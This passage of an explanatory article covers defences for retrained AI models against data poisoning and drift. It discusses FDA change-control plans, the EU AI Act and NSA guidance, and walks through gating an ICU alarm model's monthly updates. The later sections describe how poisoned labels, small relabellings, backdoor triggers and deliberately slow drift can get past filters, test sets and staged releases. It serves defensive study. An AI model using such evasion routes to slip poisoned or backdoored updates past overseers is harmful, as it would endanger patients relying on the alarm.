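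- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own.
- The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The maker may release the new version without a new application if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker can't claim that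 ability without applying again, because the plan didn't cover it.

The guidance consists of recommendations, but a maker has to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the FDA can seek to have the device seized. If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record this and keep the old version.

Two of the FDA's recommendations on testing also help against poisoning. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, so false records from one hospital won't also be in the test that is supposed to reveal them. The maker should also compare each new version with both the original device and the last version. The guidance mentions deliberate poisoning only briefly, in a question about how the maker will prevent data from being maliciously added or deleted, and refers makers to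 separate guidance on cybersecurity.

The FDA uses the term "continuous learning" only for changes that software implements automatically. It is willing to consider plans for such changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers define guardrails, which limit how far an automatic update can go. A guardrail can also limit an attacker. If the battery detector could adjust its alarm threshold only between 25 and 27 °C, the insider's hundred false readings would have raised it to 27 °C instead of 28.6 °C. A neural network has no single number to restrict, so its maker has to set limits on measured performance instead, and a backdoor may not change that performance.

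The FDA issued the current edition of the guidance in August 2025 under the same title, and it keeps the three-part plan. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on research by Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI devices did not use these plans between 2023 and 2025. The researchers call this a missed opportunity, although a maker that intends to keep its model fixed has little need for a plan.

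### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sorting job applications and AI used as a safety component in a water supply. A detector like the one at the water-treatment plant might qualify if it were used as a safety component. A code editor such as Cursor probably would not be high-risk.

Article 15 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to deal with feedback loops in any system that continues to learn. A feedback loop arises when a model's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a hospital uses a model to select which patients get a blood test for an infection. Nobody tests the other patients, so any who are infected are recorded as healthy in the next training set, and the new version learns to miss such cases too, even though no attacker is involved. The hospital could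 break the loop by testing a small random sample of the patients the model didn't select.

The same article requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. This list covers most of the attacks in the earlier cases, but "where appropriate" leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. The term "unauthorised third parties" also fits a hacker better than a user who gives dishonest ratings through an ordinary account.

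Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, has an equivalent of the FDA's plan. A system that keeps learning after release does not need a new conformity assessment (the check before a product goes on sale) for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The article is much less detailed than the FDA's guidance about what that documentation should contain.

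None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. In the Act as adopted, those products included medical devices.

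The lack of finished technical standards was a main reason for the delay. Article 15 contains no test methods or numerical limits, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU has published the references to their harmonised standards, a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The two bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, and the cybersecurity standard was still in preparation when the European Commission proposed the delay that November.

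### Advice on checking the data

Weber and Franke focus on the data. Their control CO04 is gated retraining on the collected production data and the model's outputs, with countermeasures against poisoning. CO05 adds backups of intermediate versions for rollback. They don't specify which tests a new version has to pass before release, while the FDA's approach is most detailed about these tests.

The joint guidance *AI Data Security*, from the NSA and its partners, is the most specific about data, and its use is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the American cybersecurity agency CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

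The agencies recommend filtering the data before every round of training and revalidating the model whenever it takes in new data or user feedback. They want operators to protect this incoming data as strictly as the original training data. This would help when a team checks live data only for its effect on current output.

| | FDA plan | EU AI Act | Weber and Franke | NSA and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
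| Binding? | Once authorised | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
| Checks on new data | Quality checks and controls on tampering, which the maker describes | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Countermeasures such as TRIM | Known sources, signatures, filtering before each training |
| Tests before release | Against the original and the last version | No set method in Article 15 | Not specified | Validation whenever new data enters |
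| If something goes wrong | Criteria for rollback, if applicable | Backup or fail-safe plans as one option | Stored intermediate versions | Signed record of data changes |

### One batch through the gate

Suppose the maker of the intensive-care alarm retrains it every month. Forty hospitals each send 500 recordings, which doctors have labelled by whether the patient became unstable. The patient became unstable in about 4 per cent of the recordings.

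Each hospital signs its files so that the maker can check their source, and the maker verifies the signatures and hashes before storing the batch. The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only database, where corrections are added as new signed entries and the old entries remain. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of training, they advise stopping to audit the database. A dishonest hospital employee can still sign and submit false labels.

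An outlier filter compares each hospital's data with its usual pattern. If a hospital that normally reports about 20 unstable patients in 500 reports 45, far more than chance would explain, the maker sets those recordings aside and calls the hospital, which may have had a flu outbreak. The filter would miss an attacker who relabels five unstable patients as stable, because a drop from 20 to 15 is within the normal monthly variation. It might also discard genuine recordings from unusual patients, from which the model has the most to learn.

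**Training.** The maker trains a copy of the current model on the accepted recordings, away from the hospitals' live systems. It stores the new model with a list of the batches used to train it.

**Fixed test set.** The new version then runs on recordings from hospitals that supply no training data. The size of this set determines how small a loss the maker can detect. If the measured sensitivity is $s$ and the set contains $n$ unstable patients, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

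$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

At a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points for 500 unstable patients and 0.8 for 5,000. Running the old and new versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. The maker also has to keep the test set away from its developers, who would gradually learn how to do well on it through repeated use. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

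**Limited release.** For two weeks, the new version runs beside the old one in two hospitals. Staff hear only the old version's alarms, and doctors review the cases where the versions disagree. This finds problems that the test set doesn't reveal, such as errors with a new type of sensor, without exposing patients to an untested alarm.

The maker should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback to an earlier version, and who can order it. The FDA asks makers about rollback criteria. If false labels arrived in April and the maker discovers them in July, it can't go back to the June version, because that was built from April's. It has to restore the March version and retrain it on the clean data collected since. It can do this only if it kept the March version and knows which batches went into each later one. It must also remove the false labels from storage.

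### What can still get through

A backdoor is the hardest attack to catch at this gate, because the test recordings are unlikely to contain its trigger. The limited release won't reveal it either, since the attacker can wait to use the trigger until every hospital has the new version. Searching the model for hidden triggers, as teams did in ESA's competition, is not yet reliable enough to catch the backdoors that both checks miss.

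The NSA and its partners suggest combining several models, because poisoned data may reach only some of them. The maker could divide the 40 hospitals into five groups, train one model on each group, and sound the alarm when at least three models agree. False data from one hospital would affect only one model. But each model would learn from a fifth of the data, and a backdoor in a shared base model would affect all five. For base models, the agencies recommend asking the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. This would not protect against poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

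They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. The 250-document experiment, published later in 2025, is a reason not to rely on this if the trigger is rare.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose the alarm starts with a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the maker accepts a loss of up to 2 percentage points, and each monthly update loses 1.5. If the maker compares each version only with the previous one, every update passes, and sensitivity falls to 81 per cent after six months. If the maker compares each version with the original device, as the FDA recommends, the first update passes at 88.5 per cent and the second fails at 87.

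The NSA and its partners write that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb may hold for most incidents, but it could mislead operators here because an attacker who knows it has a good reason to go slowly. An operator should treat a gradual change as unexplained until somebody has found a cause, such as an ageing sensor.

Comparing a new version with an old one can mislead, because the old version may be wrong about present conditions. If hospitals replace their sensors, a test set from before the change will favour a model that suits the old ones. The maker therefore also needs recent test data, checked as carefully as the training data. If a new version does better on the recent data but worse on the old set, a person has to decide whether the old cases still matter.

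Checking a corrected version also takes time. Suppose new sensors reduce the alarm's sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent, and there are 100 unstable patients a week across the hospitals. The alarm then misses ten more patients every week until the corrected version arrives. A six-week check would therefore lead to 60 additional missed patients, compared with 20 for a two-week check. The NSA and its partners warn that drift becomes harder to correct the longer an operator leaves it.

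Cursor prioritises speed, testing and releasing a new Composer within about five hours, and a bad code suggestion is usually easier to undo than a missed alarm. A medical device maker can reduce the harm from waiting without skipping checks by warning hospitals about the new sensors, or by advising them to keep the old ones until the update is ready. It can also include a narrow adjustment, such as recalibration for a new sensor, in its authorised plan beforehand. That adjustment then needs only a short test, while full retraining still goes through every check.
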